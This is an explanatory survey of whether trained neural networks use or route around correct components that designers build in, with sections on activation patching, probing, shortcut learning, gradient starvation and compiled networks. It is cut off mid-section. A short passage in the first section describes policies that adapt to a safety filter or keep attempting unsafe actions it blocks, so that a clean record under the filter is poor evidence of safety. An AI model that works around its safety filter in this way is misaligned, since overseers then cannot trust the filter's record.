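# When training supplies a correct internal routine: whether neural networks rely on it or route around it

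## What it means for a network to rely on a part it was given

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. People rarely choose the weights themselves. A training procedure adjusts them on examples until the network's answers are good enough, which also determines how the network arrives at those answers. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an indirect style of programming.

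Designers sometimes already know a correct method for part of a network's task. A supplied routine is a working computation, such as an exact calculator or a rule that blocks dangerous actions, that designers put into the network or beside it and that training did not find. The trained network may not use this routine, even if it is correct. A network relies on the routine when its output depends causally on the routine, so that changing the routine changes the output. It bypasses the routine when it gets its answer by another route and the routine has little effect.

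### How networks compute and how they learn

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them according to its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list on. The numbers a layer produces on a particular input are called its activations.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Backpropagation works backward from the output to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Usually the loss depends only on the output, so two networks that give the same answers by different internal routes have the same loss.

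Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, describes the stream as a kind of memory that each layer reads from and writes to. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give each position and brings over a weighted mixture of the information there. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately.

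Attention heads and MLP layers add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the representation of the input and the other terms are what the attention and MLP layers have written so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points to the benefit, which is that no layer has to rebuild everything from scratch. The same property matters a good deal for supplied parts. If a designer puts an adder into one layer of a transformer, the original numbers can still travel past it in the stream, and a later layer can read them and do the sum again.

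### Five ways to supply an adder

For example, a network might have to add three one-digit numbers, x, y and z, and its designer might have a correct adder for x and y.

The designer can write the adder into the network as frozen weights, which training cannot change. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) did this for six-digit arithmetic in two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, by widening the residual stream and placing hand-computed circuits in the added dimensions. The models then got 99.17% and 100% of the problems right. Fine-tuning (further training) on 12,800 arithmetic examples instead brought the same models only to 42.2% and 61.7%. Sah did no training after the grafting, so gradient descent could not have learned to bypass the circuits.

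In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) inserted a module after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and froze the model's own weights. The module contains a fixed, exact calculator between two trainable parts. The first part extracts the numbers and the operation from the text. The second writes the result into later tokens through gates, which are learned weights that set how strongly the result changes each token. If the gates were near zero, the calculator would still run correctly but have almost no effect on the model's output.

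The designer can load the adder as starting weights and let training change them, instead of freezing it. Compiled weights like those *Tracr* produces can be used this way, and so could Sah's circuits if someone later fine-tuned the whole model.

When the designer sets a target for internal activity, the adder stays in the training program, outside the network. The designer penalises the network when chosen internal values don't behave as the adder's would. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks this way, with a small symbolic model as the target.

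The other two methods suit actions and conduct better than arithmetic. A safety filter, or shield, is separate from the learner and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. In *FAITH* (2026), for instance, the policy (the network that proposes actions) has no safety term in its reward, and the filter affects its learning only through what happens after a correction. A detector is a classifier that scores a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for an unwanted property such as lying. Designers can include that score in the training signal, so that the model loses reward when the detector flags that property.

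Of the parts a network can be given, it computes only with frozen weights and starting weights, which lie between input and output. Training uses internal targets and detectors to score the network and adjust its weights, but the trained network produces its answers without them. A safety filter is a mixed case because the policy does not compute with it, but the complete system does, since actions pass through the filter before they take effect.

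### What can become of the adder

If the network relies on the adder, later layers take x + y from it and add z. Dietz and Klakow's results are good circumstantial evidence of this kind of reliance. Their model scored 99% on a standard arithmetic benchmark, while a version with the same number of added trainable weights but no calculator scored 70%. On multiplication, the model with the calculator scored 99% and the one without it scored 22%. If the rest of the model multiplies that badly, the correct products presumably come from the calculator.

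If the network bypasses the adder, other weights compute x + y + z from the original numbers, and the network does not use the adder's result. Dietz and Klakow also tried a hybrid with a trainable connection that bypassed the calculator. Its accuracy varied widely and ended lower overall than the accuracy of the module without the connection. They suspect that the trainable route converged faster than the route through the calculator and generalised poorly. That would fit a partial bypass, although accuracy figures do not measure how much of each answer came through the trainable connection.

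Training can also alter an adder that was supplied as starting weights. The adder might come to return x + y + 1 while a later layer subtracts the 1, and the network's answers would stay correct throughout. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked the components that carry out addition and subtraction in Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and found that components and connections changed during further training while accuracy improved. Those circuits were themselves built by training, so the result doesn't show whether a hand-written adder would change too.

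The network may also keep the adder and develop a backup, a component that contributes little during normal operation but more when another component is removed.

A network can pass from one of these conditions to another during training. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave a network a compiled if-then rule for a task on images of handwritten digits: return the image unchanged if it shows a 1, otherwise turn it into a 1. The network had to learn how to recognise a 1 and how to make an image of one. For roughly the first 100 updates, it used the branch that copies the image for every input. After 150 updates it did not use that branch at all, so someone who examined it at update 200 would have reported a bypass. Over the rest of the run, which lasted about 3,000 updates in total, it slowly began using the branch again for images of 1s.

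### Ablation and the swap test

An experimenter has to interfere with a network to find out which condition it is in. Ablation means removing a component's signal, by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and observing the effect on the output. The swap test also uses a value from another input, but checks more specifically whether the output changes to what that value implies. Much of the literature calls this an interchange intervention or activation patching, two terms that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat as synonyms.

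Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with the three-number sum. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6, and the partial sum of the first two numbers is 3. On (4, 5, 6), the partial sum is 9. The experimenter runs the first input again but replaces its partial sum with 9. If the output depends on the partial sum, the network should now add 9 to the third number, 3, and answer 12. More generally, the answer should be x′ + y′ + z, where x′ and y′ come from the second input and z from the first. The hypothesis stands only if this holds for every pair of inputs.

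The table shows the results of applying each intervention to the adder on the input (1, 2, 3). The altered adder returns a sum that is one too high. The idealised backup stays inactive while the adder outputs any sum and takes over completely when that output is removed.

| Condition | Normal answer | Adder's value from (4, 5, 6) swapped in | Adder's output set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the adder | 6 | 12 | 3 |
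| Bypasses it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Has altered it | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Keeps it, with a backup | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The networks all give the same answers in normal operation, so testing them on the task cannot show whether they rely on the part. The swap test alone does not detect the altered adder, because the value swapped in comes from the same altered part. Comparing the part's output with the true sum does detect the alteration. If zeroing were the only test, the backup would look like a bypass.

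A real network may not compute the partial sum x + y anywhere. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) ran swap tests on GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it added three numbers, and had to consider five possibilities for each layer: nothing summed yet, any one of the three pairs summed, or everything summed. Backups in real networks also seldom make up for the whole loss. Researchers use the term "self-repair" for the portion of the expected damage that the rest of the network prevents.

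The swap test also works on language. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs. In the first two, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. In the third, it reads the Colosseum sentence with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two sentences.

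Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer swaps to ablation because a swap lets the experimenter choose what to vary. In a sentence about a landmark's location, setting an activation to zero destroys everything it carries, including the fact that the sentence is English and that it concerns a location. Swapping in the activation from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language and keeps the landmark. They also warn that when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one has no effect, so both look unused. The remedy is to put a correct value into a run that would otherwise go wrong and check whether the right answer returns.

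### Present, readable, used

People who say that a network "has" an adder may mean that the adder is present, that its values can be read out, or that the network's output depends on those values.

Presence is a fact about the weights: feed the part two numbers and it returns their sum. To show that a value is readable, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and tries to predict the quantity of interest. Neither finding establishes use. Geiger and colleagues prove the point with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes three internal values from the inputs x, y and z:

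- x + y
- x + y + z
- z

The output weights on these are 0, 1 and 0. A probe recovers x + y perfectly, but replacing that value with any other number does not change the answer.

Trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which takes patches of an image as its tokens, to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes read the total from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches between images did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly, but moving the activation of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. So information can be easier to read where the network no longer uses it than where it does. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, though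 the study tested only one model on artificial pictures. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many task variables from the internal state, but removing the directions the probes had found did about as much harm as removing random ones.

The distinction has been standard for some years. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces it to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and to "amnesic probing", which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. This method deletes the information a probe has found and measures how behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues caution that a sufficiently complex probe may compute the quantity itself, in which case even calling the quantity "readable" is too strong. They also note that if deleting the information changes nothing, the network may still have been using it,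 because a redundant copy or another pathway could have preserved the behaviour.

### Why the answer matters

Designers often supply a part so that they can inspect it, but they can learn about the network's behaviour this way only if that behaviour depends on the part. In the digit experiment, the finished network of Velez-Ginorio and colleagues mishandled an image of a 1 that resembled a 2. They looked at the value entering the compiled if-then rule and found that the network was treating the image as something other than a 1. When they corrected that value by hand, the network gave the right output. They then added a training penalty for mistakes at that point, which fixed the error. If the network had been bypassing the rule, they could still have read and corrected the value, but the output would not have changed.

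A policy that depends on a safety filter can be dangerous without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes earlier reports that a policy unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. The filter stops them, so the system's safety record stays clean. A policy can also adapt to its filter. The robot policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn to avoid needless overrides, and each is deployed with the same filter it trained with, a condition the paper calls critical. If an operator removes the filter, the system carries out the policy's proposed actions unchecked, and a clean record with the filter is poor evidence that those actions are safe.

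## What gradient descent does when two routes give the right answer

The loss is the same whether a network uses a supplied routine or another route that gives the same answers. How much the network relies on each depends on how fast each route's weights grow during training. Even a network with only two weights shows this.

### Two routes and two weights

Suppose a network receives a number x and must output x. Its designer has supplied a part that already has the right answer and delivers it at a fixed strength k, as the signal kx. The network can also read x directly. It learns one weight for each route:

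$$\hat{y} = k\,a\,x + b\,x$$

The network gives the right answer whenever ka + b = 1, and many pairs of weights satisfy this. It relies entirely on the supplied part when a = 1/k and b = 0, and bypasses it when a = 0 and b = 1.

Let both weights start at zero and learn at the same rate η, and let the loss be half the average squared error. If e = 1 − ka − b is the error that remains and m is the average of x², gradient descent in very small steps gives

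$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\, m\, k\, e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \eta\, m\, e$$

So a always grows k times as fast as b, and since both start at zero, a = kb throughout training. Training stops when ka + b = 1. Putting kb in place of a turns this into k²b + b = 1, so the two routes end up contributing

$$ka = \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

The strength is squared because a stronger signal makes *a* grow faster and also makes each unit of *a* add more to the output. The table shows three trained networks with an input of 10.

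| Strength k | Learned a | Learned b | Supplied part's share | Normal output | Output with the supplied signal set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 9 |

The supplied part has the right answer in all three networks, so correctness alone does not determine how much a network relies on it. The learned weight a is also a poor measure of reliance, because it is 0.3 both in the network that relies on the part for 90% of its answer and in the one that relies on it for 10%.

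The split also depends on how much the network has learned before the designer adds the part. If it has already learned b = 0.9, only a tenth of the error is left to divide, so even a part with strength 3 ends up supplying only 9% of the answer. If b has already reached 1, the error is zero and a never changes.

The toy model assumes plain gradient descent, whereas common optimisers such as Adam partly even out the step sizes of different weights. If both weights always took equal steps, the supplied share would be k/(1 + k), which is 75% for k = 3. The direct route is also unrealistically easy, since the alternative in a real network usually requires many weights and nonlinear steps.

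The most important simplification is that the two signals are exact copies. If the direct route carried x plus random noise, the lowest loss would be at a = 1/k and b = 0 for every k, and the network would reach it with enough training. Strength determines the final split between the routes only when more than one split gives the lowest loss.

### Shortcuts and simple rules

Research on shortcut learning deals with the same choice in larger networks. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. A 2020 survey by Geirhos and colleagues, *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, made the term standard. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) repeats a thought experiment about a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can reach zero training loss either by learning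 chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but only a network that has learned chess can play without them.

Real cases are less clear-cut. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia-recognition networks that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from particular hospitals.

The best-known experiments on why this happens date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measured the simplicity of a feature (a usable property of the input) by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows.

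In one experiment, researchers stacked two pictures into each of 50,000 training images. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four standard image networks, then ran a swap test on the input, replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photo had no effect on the networks' scores, but replacing the digit scrambled them. The photos were learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photos.

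In a second experiment, each example had 50 features, and the simplest was the least accurate. A single cut-off on that feature gave 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 allowed 100% accuracy but needed six cut-offs, because the two classes alternated along it. Small networks trained on all 50 features used only the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. With that feature removed, networks of the same sizes learned the others from the same number of examples and scored 100%. Networks could similarly ignore an exact supplied routine and use a rough rule if later layers need a complicated boundary to use the routine's output.

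### How one route slows the learning of another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which the most frequent features use up the gradient needed to learn rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later worked out the theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Under this loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. An example that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence therefore has one-fiftieth of the effect it had at 50%. Once a fast-learned feature has made the network confident, little gradient remains for learning anything else from the same examples. In the chess book, a network that had learned to use the arrows would have almost no gradient left for learning the game.

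They formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The two-weight network behaves the same way, since b = 1/(1 + k²) falls as k rises.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect with coloured digits. The network had to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but 10% of the time in the test. A random 25% of the labels were wrong, so no rule based on shape could score above 75%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test.

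They then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colour, but it had also learned the shapes, which outweighed the colour in the test. The settings for every method were chosen with access to the test condition, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

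Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that limiting confidence does not go far enough. They analysed linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers, trained on data that falls into clusters. Features of large clusters are learned faster, and they also keep more weight once training has finished. For two clusters at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the formula for the final weight is

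$$|w_i| = \frac{\pi_i}{\sigma^2 + \pi_i}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the cluster's share of the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the spread within clusters. With shares of 95% and 5% and a spread of 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33. With a spread of 0.001 they are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. Lim and colleagues show that this imbalance can persist even when the training method limits confidence, and their experiments found similar patterns in nonlinear networks. By the same reasoning, a supplied part that helps on only a few training examples would get little weight even if it is always right on those.

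### Predictive features and available ones

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability in two ways. Amplification makes the feature's signal larger, as k does in the two-weight network. Nesting passes the feature through random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo to recover it.

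The artificial datasets had 3,200 training examples and two features spread over 100 input numbers. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was no more accurate than that. Since the two were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so the researchers measured how much more each network used the shortcut than the ideal classifier would.

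When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. In one setting, a shortcut with 85% predictivity and 64 times the core feature's amplification produced a clear bias, which grew as the researchers added layers. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias. The effect also appeared with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where an image network relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels.

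Linear networks showed little of this bias, and Hermann and colleagues proved that, under their simplifying assumptions, linear networks lack it and networks with a common nonlinear step have it. In their setup, each feature carried some information that the other lacked, so the data could determine the best weights. The two-weight network is also linear, but it is sensitive to strength because its two signals are copies, which leaves the best weights undetermined.

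A linear model becomes sensitive to size again when it has enough inputs to fit the training data perfectly in many ways. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse linear classifiers trained on the activations of a larger network. Among all the settings that classify every training example correctly, gradient descent tends toward the one that does so by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. The cost of using a direction in the data is then

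$$\frac{(\text{contribution of the direction})^2}{\text{variance along the direction}}$$

so directions with large signals are cheap. The same rule gives the result for the two-weight network. If the supplied route contributes c, the total cost is c²/k² + (1 − c)², and the lowest cost is at c = k²/(1 + k²).

Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the advantage of large signals. Holstege and colleagues tested it on 1,000 artificial examples with a core feature, a misleading feature five times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and a varying number of pure noise features. Without whitening, and with enough noise features, the classifier used the misleading feature for most examples and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions. With whitening, it was almost perfectly accurate on new data as long as there were fewer noise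 features than examples, and still much more accurate than without whitening when there were more. Whitening cannot separate two signals that are exact copies, because they form a single direction.

### The intended feature is often learned anyway

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the feature its designers wanted. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network trained on these images got 73.8% right in its worst group, the combination of bird and background it handled least well. When the researchers put the test birds on a plain grey background, accuracy in the worst group was 93.7%. Another network, trained on images where the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the ordinary test and 94% on the grey one.

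The network's output on an image was close to the sum of two scores, one for the bird and one for the background, much as the two-weight network adds its two routes. The bird's score was reliable, but the background's could outweigh it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced only the network's last layer, training the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The table shows accuracy in the worst group on four benchmarks before and after this change.

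| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The networks in the table were pretrained on large general datasets, so they may have had useful features from the start. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same when they repeated Shah and colleagues' stacked-image experiment without pretraining. If the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a simple classifier could identify the other half of the image from the network's activations almost as well as if the network had trained on that half alone. If the digit always matched, this still worked when the other half was a second digit or an item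 of clothing, but not when it was a photo of a car or truck.

That failure could also affect designers who supply a correct routine, because the routine and a correct alternative agree on every training example, as the digit and the photo did when they always matched. If the alternative is much simpler to learn, the network may never learn to use the routine's output. A frozen routine would still be present, but retraining the last layer could not make the network use it if no layer in between had learned to pass its output forward.

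The gain from last-layer retraining comes mainly from examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining had no advantage over ordinary training when the new data had the same imbalance between groups as the old, but a large one when the groups were better balanced. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining works because the network processes unfamiliar images differently from its training images. A designer who wanted to shift a network back toward a supplied routine would probably need examples where the network's own route gives the wrong answer.

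Even balanced data may not remove the shortcut completely. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on datasets including medical data and found that the retrained networks remained susceptible to misleading features.

### When early favourites take over

Some networks contain several modules and a router that chooses which module processes each input. These networks are prone to module collapse, in which the router comes to send nearly every input to one or two modules.

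*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) uses points along two different straight lines to explain why a router can come to favor one module. Ideally, a different module would learn each line. At the start all the modules fit the points badly, but one happens to be better than the others, so the router chooses it for points from both lines. Only the chosen module is trained, so it improves and the router chooses it more often. It settles on a single line that fits both sets of points poorly. The other modules could do better with training, but they look worse whenever the router chooses.

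*Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) countered this by changing the order of training. The method assigns each training example to a module, then trains the modules and the router for many steps before reassigning any examples. This gives each module time to improve on its examples before they can be moved to another. The method was tested on next-word prediction, measured by perplexity (lower is better). Choosing one of 15 modules for each word gave a perplexity of 229.7, compared with 247.4 for a single fixed module and 422.6 for an earlier routing method that adds random noise to its choices. Choosing three of the 15 gave 246.5, slightly worse than the 241.3 of three fixed modules.

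Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, added two terms to the loss of an image classifier. One rewards clearly choosing a single module for each image, and the other rewards using all the modules evenly across a batch. With four modules, the effective number in use was 3.97, against 3.25 for a trained router with standard balancing terms. Accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. They also checked that the modules affected the output. Removing one cut accuracy by 22 points on the image classes that mostly used it and by 11 points on the others.

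They also found that modules which are all active during training do not work reliably when only one is active afterwards, because each has learned to depend on the others. Choosing one module at a time during training avoided the problem.

A supplied module can benefit or suffer from this early advantage. It is correct from the first step, but the layers that feed it and read from it may still be random, so routing through it can at first work as badly as routing through an untrained module. An early loss isn't always permanent. In the digit experiment of Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, the network completely stopped using the compiled if-then rule, then slowly began using it again.

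### What theory predicts for supplied parts

Theory predicts that a network will use a supplied part if it is available early in training and its output is strong and easy for later layers to read. An adder that meets these conditions from the first step should do most of the network's addition. The same adder should do little of it if its output is weak or takes several layers to decode, or if the adder becomes available only after the network has learned to add.

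Hermann and colleagues deliberately varied strength and readability, so the evidence for those is more direct than the evidence for timing. The timing evidence is mostly indirect because these experiments changed how large, simple or common a feature was, and the order of learning changed as a result. The head start in the two-weight network shows why timing should matter, but it is a calculation about a very small network.

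A network can still learn to rely on a component added late if its own route is poor. Dietz and Klakow added their calculator after the language model had finished training, which should have made the model less likely to rely on it, but the model multiplied so badly alone that there was still plenty of error for the calculator to remove. The same theory predicts that a model would make little use of a calculator added late for tasks it already does well.

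## Networks with a hand-written routine built in before training

If the reasoning in the previous section is right, a network should rely most on a correct part that is present from the first training step. The digit experiment by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues comes close to testing this, because the network started with a compiled if-then rule and a frozen path for copying images.

### Compiling a conditional

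Velez-Ginorio and colleagues wrote the choice between copying the input and drawing a 1 in Cajal, a small programming language whose programs compile to matrices. In compiled form, "true" is the pair of numbers (1, 0) and "false" is (0, 1). The compiler turns "if c then p else q" into a weighted sum:

$$\text{output} = c_1\,p + c_2\,q$$

The sum is p if c is exactly true, q if c is exactly false, and a blend of the two for values in between. Most programming languages for neural networks instead use a hard branch, which returns p if c₁ is exactly 1 and q otherwise. A small change in c₁ then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and training cannot improve the part of the network that selects the branch.

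The compiled network had three paths from the 784 input pixels. One path, with 100 hidden units, learned to compute the condition c. Another was a frozen matrix that copied the image. The third, with 300 hidden units, learned to draw a 1. The conditional then combined the copy and the drawing to produce the network's output.

The compiled network was compared with an ordinary network that had 400 hidden units. The paper gives both networks 627,200 trainable weights, although the layer sizes it lists for the compiled network add up to only 549,000. By either count, the compiled network had no more trainable weights than the ordinary one.

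The drawing path received the whole image, so it could in principle have learned to copy 1s as well as draw them. The frozen path would then have been unnecessary, and the network could have bypassed it.

### Use, disuse and slow return

Training and test loss did not separate the two networks well, because a network that draws the same 1 for every input is right about most digits. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues therefore also measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the input image and the output image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

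$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{average squared pixel error}}$$

A PSNR of 20 means a typical pixel error of 10% of the full range, and a PSNR of 40 means 1%. When the input was a 1, networks that copied it almost perfectly scored between 30 and 40, and networks that drew a generic 1 scored about 20.

The researchers trained each network on 60,000 pairs of images. They did 80 runs per network, one for each combination of 5 random seeds, 4 learning rates and 4 batch sizes (the number of examples per update). The ordinary network quickly learned to draw a generic 1 for every input and did not improve after that. By the end of training, the compiled network returned near-identical copies of most 1s. With each network at its best settings, the compiled network did better than the ordinary one, both for a fixed number of updates and for a fixed amount of data. The ordinary network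 they tested did not learn the task, but Velez-Ginorio and colleagues think that some ordinary network probably could.

The compiled network at first copied every input, then copied none, and only slowly went back to copying the 1s, probably because the usefulness of copying changed during training. At the start, the drawing path produces noise, while the frozen path produces a recognisable digit. Once the drawing path can make a 1, copying the input only adds error for about eight digits in nine, and the quickest way to reduce that error is to stop copying altogether. After that, copying would help only with the 1s. The frozen path is correct throughout, but the network can't benefit from it until it learns to tell a 1 from the other digits.

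The evidence that the trained network relied on the frozen path is good but indirect. The network copied 1s far more accurately than a network without such a path. Changing the condition by hand also corrected the output for one misclassified 1, so the choice of branch mattered for that image.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues did not remove the frozen path from a trained network. The result would have been easy to interpret, because the conditional is the last step and no later layer could compensate. With the copy set to zero, the output would be c₂ times the drawing. The 1s would have disappeared if the network was relying on the frozen path, whereas good copies would have remained if the drawing path had learned to copy. A swap test would have been just as simple, replacing the copied image with a different one and checking whether the new image came out.

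### Correct values or just the right arrangement

A compiled routine changes a network's arrangement and gives it correct values, and either change could help it learn. A second experiment by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues separated the two. The network saw two digits and had to report whether one was even and the other odd.

In the compiled version, a separate trainable network reads each digit and outputs two numbers, e for "even" and o for "odd". The compiled conditional combines them like this:

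$$\text{same} = e_1 e_2 + o_1 o_2, \qquad \text{different} = e_1 o_2 + o_1 e_2$$

The conditional is therefore a table of eight weights, all 0 or 1, applied to four products. For the control, the researchers kept the two digit-reading networks and the four products but replaced the eight weights with random numbers that training could change. They also tried a Church encoding, which represents true and false as functions that choose between two options, and an ordinary network that received both images at once. All four networks had between 628,000 and 633,600 trainable weights.

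The networks with the compiled conditional and the Church-encoded conditional learned fastest and did about equally well. The network with the random matrix did slightly worse, and the ordinary network generally did poorly. Three variants of the task gave similar results.

The random matrix has the compiled network's arrangement without its correct values, so it helps separate the effects of the two. A good part of the compiled network's advantage over the ordinary one came from reading each digit separately and multiplying the results, and the correct values added a smaller gain. Without the random matrix as a control, the whole advantage might have seemed to come from having a correct rule. The smaller gain is still hard to attribute exactly because the compiled weights were fixed and the random ones could change, perhaps into something equivalent to the correct rule.

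A network can also compensate for a wrong rule while still using it. If the designer had swapped the routine's two outputs by mistake, the routine would return "same" when one digit was even and the other odd. One of the digit-reading networks could then learn to label even digits "odd" and odd digits "even". Every final answer would be right, even though the network as a whole depended completely on a faulty routine.

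With the correct routine, the loss still does not determine which label means "even", because e₁e₂ + o₁o₂ keeps the same value if both digit-reading networks swap their labels. A designer inspecting the values entering the routine could find them all reversed, even though the network works perfectly and relies on the routine.

*Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025), a follow-up that adds loops to Cajal, found an even smaller benefit from correctness. The task was to take an image of a digit n and blur it vertically n times. The compiled loop repeated a blurring step up to 10 times, and the network had to learn both the blur and the number of repetitions. The control replaced the loop with a random matrix. Over 10 seeds, 3 learning rates and 3 batch sizes, the two networks learned about equally well, as measured by the PSNR between the output and the target image. An ordinary image network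 applied much the same blur to every digit.

Of the two successful networks, the one with the compiled loop first learned to reproduce the original image and then to blur it, while the one with the random matrix learned to blur gradually, with no copying stage.

The correct loop also made early training less stable. The loop repeats whatever step the network has learned, so if an untrained blurring step makes an image 1.5 times as bright, ten repetitions make it almost 58 times as bright.

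In a second task, the network had to blur only odd digits and leave even ones unchanged. The compiled program had the best PSNR because one of its branches returned the image exactly, and the network only had to recognise even digits to use it. It blurred about as well as before. Correct values seem to help most where the routine completes part of the task by itself.

### An algorithm that training rewrote

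The copying path in the digit experiment was frozen, so training could change how much the network used the path but not what the path did. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, instead loaded a whole algorithm as starting weights and let gradient descent change it.

Their model works like a simple computer. A fixed machine carries out basic instructions, such as reading a memory cell, adding two numbers or jumping to another line of the program. A trainable controller has one row of weights for each line. Each row determines which instruction to run, which stored numbers to use and where to put the result. The compiler fills in these rows from a written program, and the model then runs the program exactly without any training.

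An exact copy was a poor starting point for learning. The controller chooses by assigning probabilities to the options, and the compiled version puts almost all the probability on the right one. If an option has probability p, a small change in its underlying score changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.24 when p is 0.6 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so an exact program receives almost no gradient. Bunel and colleagues therefore started from a softened version, in which the correct choice was the most likely but the others kept some probability.

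The loss penalised wrong answers and every extra step the program took. The training data usually had some regularity that a faster program could exploit. For example, the linked lists in one task were always stored in order, so the program could calculate where an item was instead of following the links one by one.

The table shows the average number of steps for the original program, the best program that training found, and the best program the researchers could devise for the same data. The last column shows the share of 100 runs that ended with a program that was correct on the test cases and faster than the original.

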